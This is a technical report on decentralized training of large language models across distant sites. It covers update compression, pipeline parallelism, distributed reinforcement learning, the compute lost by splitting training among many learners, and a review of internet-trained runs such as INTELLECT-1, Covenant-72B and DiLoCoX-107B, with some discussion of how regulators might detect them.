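A 14-minute transfer is short enough if the site's local steps take longer. About 240 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need ten seconds to process a batch of 400,000 tokens with this model. A hundred local steps would take 17 minutes, so the site could send the update in the background while it trains. A site with ten times as many chips would finish the same steps in under two minutes and would need a link ten times as fast, unless it also used larger batches or merged less often.

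The 14 minutes also covers only the learner's own update. If eight learners download one another's updates directly, each receives seven, or 76 GB. That takes an hour and 40 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, and finishing in 17 minutes requires about 600 Mbit/s. A developer whose sites have 10 Gbit/s links hardly needs these techniques, since sending the updates as 8-bit numbers would be enough by itself for an interval of this length. Heavy compression matters most for people training over consumer or cheap commercial connections.

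### Making each update smaller

The simplest way to send less data is to use fewer bits per number. The decentralized training run INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits, and Streaming DiLoCo used 4. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, used 2 bits with a method called SparseLoCo.

Two bits can distinguish only four values, so the learner sorts the changes it has to send into four equal ranges and replaces each change with the average of its range. It sends the range numbers and a short table of the four averages. On a 512-million-parameter model, the final error was 2.70 with both 2-bit and 32-bit numbers. With 1-bit numbers it was 4.79, which means training had essentially failed.

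A learner can also leave out most of the changes to its weights. SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the largest changes in each block. When Sarfi and colleagues sent the largest 3 percent of the changes, the error was 2.70, lower than the 2.98 they got by sending a random 3 percent.

The receiver needs to know the position of each value it gets, and these positions take up most of the message. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. From each block of 4,096 values, the learner sends 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, enough to number all 4,096 places. The block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed at full precision. Positions make up six-sevenths of the 896 bits. In theory about 7.4 bits per position would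 be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that coming close to this limit slowed the system too much. Sarfi and colleagues later came within about 0.6 bits of the limit for similar settings with negligible delay.

Discarding 98 percent of every update would normally lose a lot of information. Error feedback prevents this by having each learner store what it did not send and add it to the next update. Suppose a learner has three parameters and can send only one change per merge. If the changes are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it sends the 0.9 and stores the other two. After the next round, the new changes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The learner adds 95 percent of what it stored, which gives 0.3, 0.875 and 0.195, and sends the second. Small changes that continue in one direction therefore add up until they are sent, while small changes that reverse themselves cancel out in storage without being sent.

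DeMo (Decoupled Momentum), from the startup Nous Research, uses similar ideas, but its learners exchange data after every step. Each learner sends only the largest components of its update and saves the rest. Before choosing them, the learner applies a discrete cosine transform, which is also used in image compression and re-expresses a block of numbers as a sum of waves. Sarfi and colleagues compared the approaches using eight learners and a 512-million-parameter model. The last column shows the size of an update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

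| Method | Final error | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total per learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16-bit | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 15, 8-bit | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo, 0.8% of values | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3% of values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 0.8% of values | 2.79 | 5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

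SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism when it sent 3 percent of the values, which cut the data sent by a factor of almost 900. Its designers ran this test themselves, on a small model. The gaps were narrower in a larger test with 2 billion parameters and 16 learners, where the errors were 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data parallelism.

### Which savings multiply

In principle, the savings from merging less often, using fewer bits per value and sending only some of the values multiply. The learners training Covenant-72B merged their updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent full-precision updates after every step. But each setting affects how far a developer can push the others.

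Reducing the number of bits per value is the easiest saving to combine with the others, since going from 32 bits to 2 did not measurably hurt SparseLoCo's results. Sending only the largest values does not combine well with the original DiLoCo. When Sarfi and colleagues added it, with or without error feedback, the model's error rose substantially at high compression. They suspect that DiLoCo's outer momentum keeps amplifying the few large changes it receives. SparseLoCo drops the outer momentum, and the stored leftovers, a running total of past changes, seem to serve the same purpose.

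Merging less often and sending a smaller share of the values are partly substitutes. With merges every 15 steps, SparseLoCo did best when it sent about 3 percent of the values. With merges every 100 steps, the best share was 25 percent, and the error rose from 2.70 to 2.82. The learners merged about seven times less often but sent eight times as many values at each merge, so the longer interval didn't reduce the total data sent. Keeping the share at 3 percent did reduce it, but the error rose to 2.96. Presumably a learner that trains for longer makes significant changes to more of its weights, and a short message can't carry them all.

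Overlapping communication with training and sending the model in fragments only spread traffic over time, so a developer can combine them with compression. Sarfi and colleagues combined SparseLoCo with Streaming DiLoCo's fragments on a one-billion-parameter model. Peak traffic fell from 35 to 12 MB, while total traffic and final error were unchanged.

Larger tests have combined more of these techniques but lack good comparisons. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that DiLoCoX used long intervals between exchanges, compression and overlap to train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbit/s links. Its designers claim that it ran 357 times faster than exchanging full updates after every step, with a negligible loss of quality. The 72-billion-parameter model of Lidin and colleagues has no conventionally trained counterpart, because training one would have cost too much.

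The reported exchange times should also be treated with some caution. Sarfi and colleagues measured an average of 70 seconds per exchange in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 learners, with downloads never faster than 500 Mbit/s. A learner can download about 4 GB in 70 seconds at that speed. With Covenant-72B's compression settings, the updates from the other 19 learners would total about 36 GB, so the test must have exchanged much less data than those settings imply.

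INTELLECT-1 used 8-bit numbers and merged every 100 steps. From that baseline, Epoch AI estimates that sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times larger. The estimate omits the data needed to mark which parameters are included. In the simplest scheme, this takes at least one more bit per parameter, which doubles the size of the message and cuts the gain to a factor of four.

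The estimate for overlap is more careful. INTELLECT-1's learners trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for about 7. A model n times larger takes n times as long to send. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the run needs about n² times the compute, and Epoch AI assumes the sites grow by the same factor to finish on time. Since the batch grows only slowly, the training time between merges shrinks by a factor of n^0.7. Full overlap therefore works until sending takes as long as training, which happens when n^1.7 = 38/7, or when the model is about 2.7 times larger. By the same rule, a model ten times larger needs about 50 times as much bandwidth or an equivalent cut in the data sent.

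Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit on decentralized training anytime soon, though it notes that many of the techniques remain untested at scale or in combination. The evidence supports this for sites with fast commercial links, but the conclusion is a guess for thousands of home connections, because growing bandwidth demand would soon use up the savings demonstrated so far by combining techniques.

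### The whole model at every site

Compression does not reduce the memory each learner needs to hold the whole model and AdamW's two running averages, which together take three numbers per parameter. At 4 bytes per number, a 405-billion-parameter model takes 4.9 TB, which would fill about 61 H100s with 80 GB each, before counting any working space. Sixteen H100s, the cluster size at which the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues requires registration, could hold only about 107 billion parameters this way.

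Developers can ease these limits by storing numbers less precisely or by moving some of them to a computer's ordinary memory. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100. During training, each participant kept AdamW's averages on the chips and the error-feedback store off them. For each merge, the participant swapped the two, then moved the averages back while the compressed updates were in transit. Even so, each participant needed a server far more expensive than a hobbyist could afford.

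### Splitting the model between sites

The alternative is to divide the model itself among the sites. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds a few consecutive layers. It processes a batch of text, sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the site with the next layers, and later receives gradients back from that site. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, notes that a single layer of Llama 3-70B takes up about 2 GB, so consumer hardware can take part. Long's company, Pluralis Research, builds systems of this kind.

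The drawback is that activations for every token must cross every boundary between sites. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) showed in *SWARM Parallelism* that this communication grows more slowly than computation as models get larger, which they call the square-cube law. In their simplified model, each layer multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and sends the n² numbers in the result. Doubling n makes the computation take eight times as long but the transfer only four times as long. In a real language model, n corresponds to the width, the number of values that represent each token. Doubling the width quadruples most of the computation per token and doubles the data sent.

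To test this, the researchers placed 12 layers on 12 servers, each with one V100, an older Nvidia chip, and linked them at 500 Mbit/s. The chips were busy 18 percent of the time with a small model and 82 percent with layers as wide as GPT-3's. Adding a 100-millisecond delay, roughly the delay between continents, reduced these figures to 3 and 60 percent.

Faster chips weaken the advantage because they finish computing sooner and then wait for data. In another test, Ryabinin and colleagues ran ordinary transformer layers with activations compressed to 8 bits. A group of 400 low-end T4 chips reached 46 percent of the speed they would have had with a perfect network, while 56 faster A100s reached only 32 percent of theirs.

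The volume of data is also much larger than in DiLoCo. At GPT-3's width of 12,288 and 2 bytes per number, each token requires sending about 25 kilobytes forward across a boundary and the same amount back. A trillion tokens would require about 25,000 TB in each direction. For the same text, the run with eight learners and a 405-billion-parameter model would need about 3,100 merges, and each learner would upload about 34 TB in total. Several machines can share the traffic at each boundary, but the total stays the same.

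Activations are also harder to compress than weight updates. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, explain that learners compute their updates independently, so compression errors can average out. But an error in an activation feeds into the next layer and distorts everything after it.

Pluralis's method, Protocol Models, changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) found in *Subspace Networks* that the matrices through which each layer writes its output drift toward a small set of directions during ordinary training. In a model 4,096 values wide, they restricted these matrices to 40 shared directions from the start. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the sum of these outputs also lies within those 40 directions. A site can therefore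 send 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, roughly 100-fold compression, and the next site adds back each token's starting values from a stored table.

Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 small GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia, with links as slow as 60 Mbit/s. Training was as fast as on the same system in one region, but 13 times slower without compression. They claim no loss in quality.

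Janson and colleagues could not reproduce that quality. On a one-billion-parameter model with only 8-fold compression, Pluralis's method raised the final error by 14 to 15 percent compared with no compression. Janson's own method, which learns a separate set of directions for each boundary, raised it by 1 to 2 percent. When the team ran Pluralis's method with AdamW, the optimizer that the original method adapts, the gap grew to 26 percent. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the claim of lossless 100-fold compression currently rests on Pluralis's own experiments.

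Pipeline parallelism also makes a run more fragile, because training stops if any stage has no machine left to run it. SWARM assigns several machines to each stage, routes work around those that fail and moves machines to stages that fall behind. A regulator that seized one site of a pipeline-parallel run would get only some of the model's layers, whereas a DiLoCo learner holds the whole model.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

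All of these methods concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then often improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. This stage is easier to spread across sites because most of the work is writing attempts, which requires no exchange of gradients. Kryś and colleagues put the number of passes through the model at up to 1,000 per weight update.

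A contributor needs only enough memory to run the model. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple computer with 512 GB can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The contributor sends back text and scores, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes. Contributors download more than they send, because they all need the new weights after each update. Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which one B200 updates an 8.3-billion-parameter model while Macs on home connections write the attempts. The weights take up 9 GB at 8 bits per number, so downloading them at 100 Mbit/s takes about ten minutes. The trainer publishes a new version about every ten minutes, so a Mac that downloaded each one in full would always be behind. Pluralis therefore sends only the changes to the weights.

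In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some delay in receiving new weights does little harm. Contributors typically generate training data with a version of the model that is two to five updates old while the new weights download. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. More than 800 machines generated data to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. At 8 bits per number, a full copy of its weights would take about 43 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s.

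The trainer discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, since it contained no information about what to change, so contributors had to generate more attempts for each update. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, so about 80 percent of the run's computation needed no fast links between sites.

Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, but they can't tell whether decentralization or a more general weakness in this kind of training is responsible. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

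Reinforcement learning also leaves the trainer easier to find than the rest of the run. The trainer still has to update the full model, which for a frontier model requires a tightly connected cluster or several learners that merge their results. The machines that write attempts do the same kind of computation as machines answering customers' questions, so a provider looking for signs of training could easily miss them.

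## How much compute is lost by splitting

Long sync intervals and compression let distant sites train one model over ordinary links, but the result is usually a little worse than a single cluster would get from the same computation. The gap depends mostly on the number of learners and the size of the model. With two or four learners, it is so small that some researchers find none. Nobody has measured it for thousands of learners, and the usual estimate extrapolates from experiments with at most eight.

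### Why learners drift apart

Averaging gradients loses nothing in data parallelism because all the learners calculate them from the same weights. In DiLoCo, they do so only in the first step after a merge. After that, each learner uses weights that its own share of the text has already changed. Suppose a parameter works well at 9 or 11 but badly at 10. If one learner moves it to 9 and another to 11, their average is 10. Real learners seldom diverge this badly because they return to shared weights at every merge, but the risk grows the longer they train alone.

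AdamW also works less well on small batches. It divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, which includes random noise from the choice of text. For example, if parameters A and B have true gradients of 1 and 0.1, and a single learner's gradients for both have noise with a standard deviation of 1, that learner typically moves A by about 0.71 times the learning rate per step and B by 0.10 times. Averaging eight learners leaves these typical movements unchanged. A single cluster would average the eight gradients before applying AdamW, so it would have less noise to divide by and would move A by 0.94 and B by 0.27. A higher outer learning rate can't correct both parameters, since A needs to move about 1.3 times as far and B 2.7 times as far.

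Adding learners also brings diminishing returns. Each learner's outer gradient combines a part that all the learners share with a random part that comes from its own text. Averaging the outer gradients of M learners divides the random part by √M and leaves the shared part unchanged. If the random part starts out five times as long as the shared part, averaging eight learners reduces it to 1.8 times the shared part, a hundred to half, and ten thousand to a twentieth. Beyond a few hundred learners, each new learner uses as much compute as the others but has little randomness left to remove.

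A longer sync interval lets more noise build up. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) splits the variance of a learner's total movement into the variance of each step and the covariance between every pair of steps. With H = 30 steps between syncs, there are 30 variances and 870 covariances. If the errors in different steps were independent, the covariances would be zero and the total would grow in proportion to H. When an error in one step carries over into the next, the total can grow faster, at most in proportion to the square of H.

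### Measurements with one to eight learners

Charles, Teston and colleagues, all at Google, made the most systematic measurements of this loss in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using data parallelism and DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight learners. In DiLoCo, they merged the learners' models every 30 steps. They trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so both methods used the same compute at each size. For each combination, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. They then used the patterns in these results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four learners.

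The table shows the difference between DiLoCo's error on unseen text and that of data parallelism. The last column converts the gap for eight learners into compute, using the rate at which larger data-parallel runs reduced the error.

| Parameters | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners | Extra compute needed to close the 8-learner gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 120% |
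| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 53% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 25% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | |

Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty for using several learners shrank with every increase in model size. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. The evidence for four learners is weaker because their penalty stopped shrinking after 2.4 billion parameters. It was 0.26 percent at that size, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. The researchers' fitted curves for data parallelism and four learners cross at about 4 billion parameters, so four learners should have been ahead at 10 billion.

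DiLoCo with one learner did better than data parallelism at every model size, and with two learners it did better from 2.4 billion parameters upward. But DiLoCo with one learner is just ordinary, unsplit training with an extra momentum step every 30 steps, which a developer with a single cluster could also use. Compared with one learner, two learners did no better at 10 billion parameters, and eight learners did 1.5 percent worse at 2.4 billion.

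The margins at 10 billion parameters are also smaller than the effect of choosing different settings. Charles and colleagues predicted settings for DiLoCo in two ways, and with one learner the error was 2.086 under one and 2.103 under the other, a difference of 0.8 percent. They predicted settings for data parallelism in only one way, which gave an error of 2.090. DiLoCo with two learners had an error 0.2 to 0.3 percent lower than that under either set of settings, but a better-tuned baseline might have erased this lead.

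DiLoCo has a clearer advantage when batches are large. As Charles and colleagues increased the batch size, the quality of models trained with data parallelism fell quickly. The quality of DiLoCo's models changed much less, so DiLoCo overtook data parallelism with two, four and eventually eight learners. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of text, so a developer with plenty of chips can finish sooner. In the original DiLoCo experiment, data parallelism also used an enlarged batch, which helps explain why DiLoCo with eight learners beat it.

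Two further tests suggest that the results don't depend on the particular setup. Charles and colleagues varied H from 1 to 300 and found that merging after every step (H = 1) gave the worst results. Above 1, the error rose with H, but less so in larger models. They also trained on 4 and 16 times as much text, with up to four learners, and found the same pattern. The tests with more text matter because frontier developers often use more than 20 tokens per parameter, such as about 39 for Llama 3.1-405B.

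### Extrapolating to thousands of learners

Charles and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

error ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of learners. Going from one learner to eight raises the error by 2.4 percent, which sounds small. But error falls very slowly as compute grows. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is proportional to N², so doubling it makes the model about 1.4 times larger and lowers the error by only about 3 percent. By the formula, a run with eight learners needs about 1.6 times as much compute to match a run with one.

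Epoch AI made its own estimate from the same study and put the cost of going from one learner to eight at a 1.5-fold cut in compute. If every further eightfold increase in learners costs another factor of 1.5, the loss is

1.5^(log₈ M)

Ten thousand is 8^4.43, so 10,000 learners would need 1.5^4.43, or about 6 times, as much compute as a single cluster. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it extends to 1,250 times the largest number of learners in the study. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure: the 1.6 from the formula gives a loss of almost 9-fold, while the 25 percent measured at 2.4 billion parameters gives 2.7-fold.

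The assumption that each eightfold increase in the number of learners causes the same loss is also doubtful. In the 2.4-billion-parameter model, going from one learner to two raised the error by 0.3 percent, from two to four by 0.4 percent, and from four to eight by 0.8 percent. If the increase in error keeps growing with each doubling, the estimate of a 6-fold loss is too low.

Another weakness of the formula could make the estimate too pessimistic. It applies the same percentage penalty to models of every size, although the measured penalty shrank as models grew. Charles and colleagues tested four formulas by predicting the errors of the 2.4-billion-parameter models from smaller ones, and this one was the least accurate. The most accurate puts the number of learners in the exponent of N. It works for up to eight learners but predicts absurdly large errors for 10,000, so it is no use here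 either.

Dividing the text among so many learners leaves each one with few training steps. If 10,000 learners shared the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1-405B, each would get 1.56 billion. At 400,000 tokens per step, a learner would finish its share in 3,900 steps, and with H = 100 it would merge only 39 times. Smaller batches would allow more steps, but each step would be noisier. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch grows only as about the cube root of the number of learners. If that held for 10,000 learners, the best batch for each would be about 1/440 of the best batch for one learner training alone.

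### Why other tests find no loss

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that eight learners matched data parallelism on benchmarks for models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues found a loss with eight learners at 2.4 billion parameters. These results are compatible, mainly because benchmark scores are too noisy to reveal a loss of this size.

Experiments like those in Decoupled DiLoCo could easily miss the loss of a quarter of the compute, because their test scores are noisy. Training a 2-billion-parameter model with data parallelism on ten times as much text raised its average text score from 55.1 to 61.8. If the score rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, 25 percent more training adds about 0.6 points and 50 percent more adds about 1.2. But three ways of dividing the model into fragments, which the researchers considered about equally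 good, gave averages of 54.4, 55.3 and 55.4. Scores on individual tests varied much more. Sending updates as 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers changed the model's error by only 0.09 percent, yet its score on MMMU, a test of expert-level questions about images, fell from 18.0 to 9.9.

The apparent loss also depends on how it is measured. Both studies trained each method on the same amount of text and compared the finished models. By that measure, eight learners were 1.1 percent worse at 2.4 billion parameters, which most people would call a match. But a single cluster could have reached the same error with a fifth less compute.

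The methods also differed, because Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately and Charles and colleagues did not. Separate averaging helps most with many learners. Even so, a 2-billion-parameter model's average vision score fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6 with 16, though its text score hardly changed. The researchers expect larger models and longer training to make up the difference.

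### Results with more learners and larger models

Better ways of merging may recover much of the loss. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compared versions of DiLoCo with 8 to 128 learners, all using the same total compute. MuLoCo replaces AdamW inside each learner with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across directions. IsoLoCo does something similar to the merged update, so it needs the extra calculation only once per sync interval. With eight learners, both had more than about 2 percent lower error than plain DiLoCo, and combining them added little. With more learners, IsoLoCo did better than MuLoCo.

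On Charles and colleagues' scale, a 2 percent lower error is worth about 1.5 times the compute, which is Epoch AI's entire penalty for eight learners. The two studies used different setups, so this comparison is rough. It also ranks versions of DiLoCo against one another, so it doesn't show how far 128 learners fall short of a single cluster. Muon evens out each step, but *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* points out that this doesn't guarantee an even outer gradient, because the covariances between steps can make it uneven again.

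There is little evidence on quality above 20 billion parameters, since Covenant-72B and DiLoCoX both lack good comparisons with conventional training. Epoch AI roughly checked the smaller INTELLECT-1, which used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch estimates from published benchmark results that the model would score about 98 on its index of AI capabilities, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small coding model trained around the same time with about as much compute. That suggests no severe loss, but the two models differ in size, purpose and training data, so the comparison can't rule out a loss of 1.5-fold or more.

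### A few large sites or thousands of small ones

The penalty depends on the number of learners, not their size. A developer could therefore train with only two learners, each in a large data center that falls under the US order's cluster threshold. At 10 billion parameters, two learners did as well as any single-cluster method that Charles and colleagues tried. Nobody has shown this at frontier scale, but the published results don't suggest a large loss from two sites, or even eight.

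A split run's local-equivalent compute is the compute a single cluster would need to match it. By Epoch AI's figures, a run of 10^26 FLOP has a local-equivalent compute of about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP if eight learners share it, and about 1.7 × 10^25 if 10,000 do. A model threshold counts all the compute used, including what splitting wastes, so a split run faces the same legal requirements as a single-cluster run of the same size but produces a weaker model. To match a single-cluster run of 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 learners would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP in total. One H100 running at half its peak speed would take about 38,000 years to do that much computation, compared with 6,300 years for the single-cluster run.

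Even so, a 6-fold loss does not cap what many small sites could achieve. If the extrapolation is right, ten times as many equal sites would still provide about 6.4 times as much local-equivalent compute. Memory is the more immediate obstacle, because each learner needs enough to hold the whole model. A developer can avoid both problems by using a few large sites, but those are much easier for a regulator to find.

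## Runs trained across distant sites so far, and the gap to the frontier

Some leading AI companies already split training runs across several of their own data centers, at or near frontier scale. Groups that pool hardware from many small contributors over the public internet have reached roughly a thousandth of the compute of the largest run known at the end of 2025.

The table lists the main examples. Where developers have published the numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the compute is 6 × N × D. The scores are averages of results from Lidin and colleagues, who developed Covenant-72B and tested several models in the same way on seven sets of multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and general knowledge.

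| Run | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Sites | Links | Quality against a comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 contributors | Internet | 57.7, against 61.3 for Llama 2 7B |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors | Internet | 49.0, against 61.3 for the smaller Llama 2 7B |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 contributors at a time | Up to 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | 69.6, against 69.3 for LLM360 K2 (65 billion) |
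| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines over 40 days | 200 Mbit/s | Error close to a single-cluster run, according to Pluralis |
| DiLoCoX-107B | 107 billion | Only a short test published | 20 servers | 1 Gbit/s, imposed by software | Error of 4.20, against 3.90 |
| Google DeepMind test | 12 billion | Not stated | 4 US regions | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Not stated for this model |
| GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 | Not published | Not published | Several data centers each | Not published | No comparison published |

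### Runs over the public internet

Training runs over the internet started small. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), researchers at Prime Intellect trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four learners on different continents, which merged their updates about every 68 minutes. They thought the method still needed work to be effective with larger batches and longer intervals between merges. Later that year the company organized INTELLECT-1, in which each learner had eight H100s. Lidin and colleagues calculate that the run's chips spent about 82 percent of the time training and the rest waiting for merges.

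Covenant-72B, from the startup Covenant AI, raised the figure to 94.5 percent with a model seven times larger. Anyone with a server of at least eight B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but no more than 20 at a time, with an average of 16.9. This was too few to process all the text on schedule, so the developers extended the run and held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps. Even 20 participants with eight chips each would have 160 B200s, which would fit in three of the 72-chip racks that Nvidia sells to data centers.

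Because strangers could join, Covenant AI had to check their work. A validator program tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they lowered the model's error, and ranked the participants. Each participant had its own share of the text. If an update helped more on random text than on the participant's own share, the validator gave it a negative score, since that suggested the participant had copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. The run still relied on a conventional cloud company, Cloudflare, which stored all the updates and could have cut off the participants' accounts.

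Covenant-72B scored almost the same as LLM360 K2, which an open research project trained in a conventional cluster with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is the best evidence so far that a run of this size can work over the internet without a large loss of quality. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data and training recipes. Covenant-72B also ended its training on 14 billion tokens that included instructions, mathematics and code, which may have helped its scores. It scored slightly below Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model that used nearly twice the compute, so its quality was roughly that of a model almost three years old.

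The models differed more after further training to turn them into chatbots. On grade-school mathematics, the chat version of Covenant-72B scored 63.9 and K2's scored 79.0. On a test of following instructions, Covenant-72B's scored 64.7 and K2's scored 45.5.

A run's total compute can be a poor guide to what it achieves. Nous Research trained Consilience with DeMo, the method in which learners exchange compressed updates after every step. The model used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four possible answers per question, it scored 24.2, no better than guessing. Lidin and colleagues, who reported these scores, work for a competitor. They described the Consilience run as ongoing, so a later version may have done better.

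### A run on consumer hardware

The contributors to INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B needed expensive servers because each learner held the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards. Pluralis divided the model into seven stages, and each worker held only one. Small coordinating programs passed each batch of text from stage to stage, sent more work to faster machines and skipped any that had failed.

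Over 40 days, the run recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures while still processing about 170,000 tokens per second. Conventional training copes much worse with interruptions. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's run for Llama 3.1-405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, though it had far more chips that could fail. In separate tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between machines, and quality fell only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in merges.

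Pluralis's run was far smaller than the number of contributors suggests. The pooled hardware processed 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of rated capacity. Its rated speed was therefore about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, equal to 40 H100s. Because it was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster, such a cluster could have done the same work with about 26 H100s, which would fit in four ordinary servers.

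Pluralis controlled who could take part in the run, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owned or orchestrated the machines. Its Authorizer service checked every new machine and gave it a signed credential, which expired unless the service renewed it. Another Pluralis program recorded which machines were present and when. A regulator could therefore have ordered Pluralis to stop the run or hand over its records.

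### The claimed 107-billion-parameter model

The evidence is much weaker for the largest model that anyone claims to have trained over the internet. In a press release, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) said it had trained DiLoCoX-107B in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile, and called it the largest decentralized model on record.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a short experiment and no finished model. The researchers trained a modified version of an existing 107-billion-parameter design for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. They used 20 servers, each with eight Nvidia A800 chips. To imitate distant sites, they used software to slow the connections between servers to 1 Gbit/s, and they did not report that the servers were in different places.

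The experiment ended with an error of 4.20, almost 8 percent above the 3.90 for ordinary data parallelism. Qi and colleagues call this difference negligible, but in the Google measurements of DiLoCo, a gap of only 1.1 percent corresponded to needing a quarter more compute. Both errors are also high for a model of this size. The 512-million-parameter models in the SparseLoCo tests finished at about 2.70, although errors measured on different texts are hard to compare.

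The system is also too slow for a full training run. Even with the 357-fold speedup, it processed only 3,728 tokens per second, so it would need more than nine years to process the 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B. 0G Labs could have trained the model on other hardware, but its press release describes none and cites no outside evaluation of the model. The release calls the research peer-reviewed but names only a preprint server as the place of publication.

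Epoch AI's December 2025 list of the largest decentralized pretraining runs did not include DiLoCoX-107B, and Lidin and colleagues described their own smaller model as the largest. 0G Labs has announced a public retraining of DiLoCoX-107B and promised to release the weights, checkpoints and test results when it finishes. These would let others check the retrained model, but not whether the company completed an earlier one in 2025.

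### Measuring the gap

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI considered xAI's Grok 4 the largest training run to date. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4, which puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 1,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. The gap is probably wider in local-equivalent compute, because by Epoch AI's rule for the losses from splitting, 20 learners lose a factor of about 1.8. That would make the gap nearly 2,000-fold.

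The largest training runs have presumably grown since Grok 4's release in July 2025. If they kept growing 5-fold a year, they had reached about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2026, when Covenant-72B appeared. That would be about 3,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B over the internet. The frontier figure is a projection of the trend, not an estimate for any particular model.

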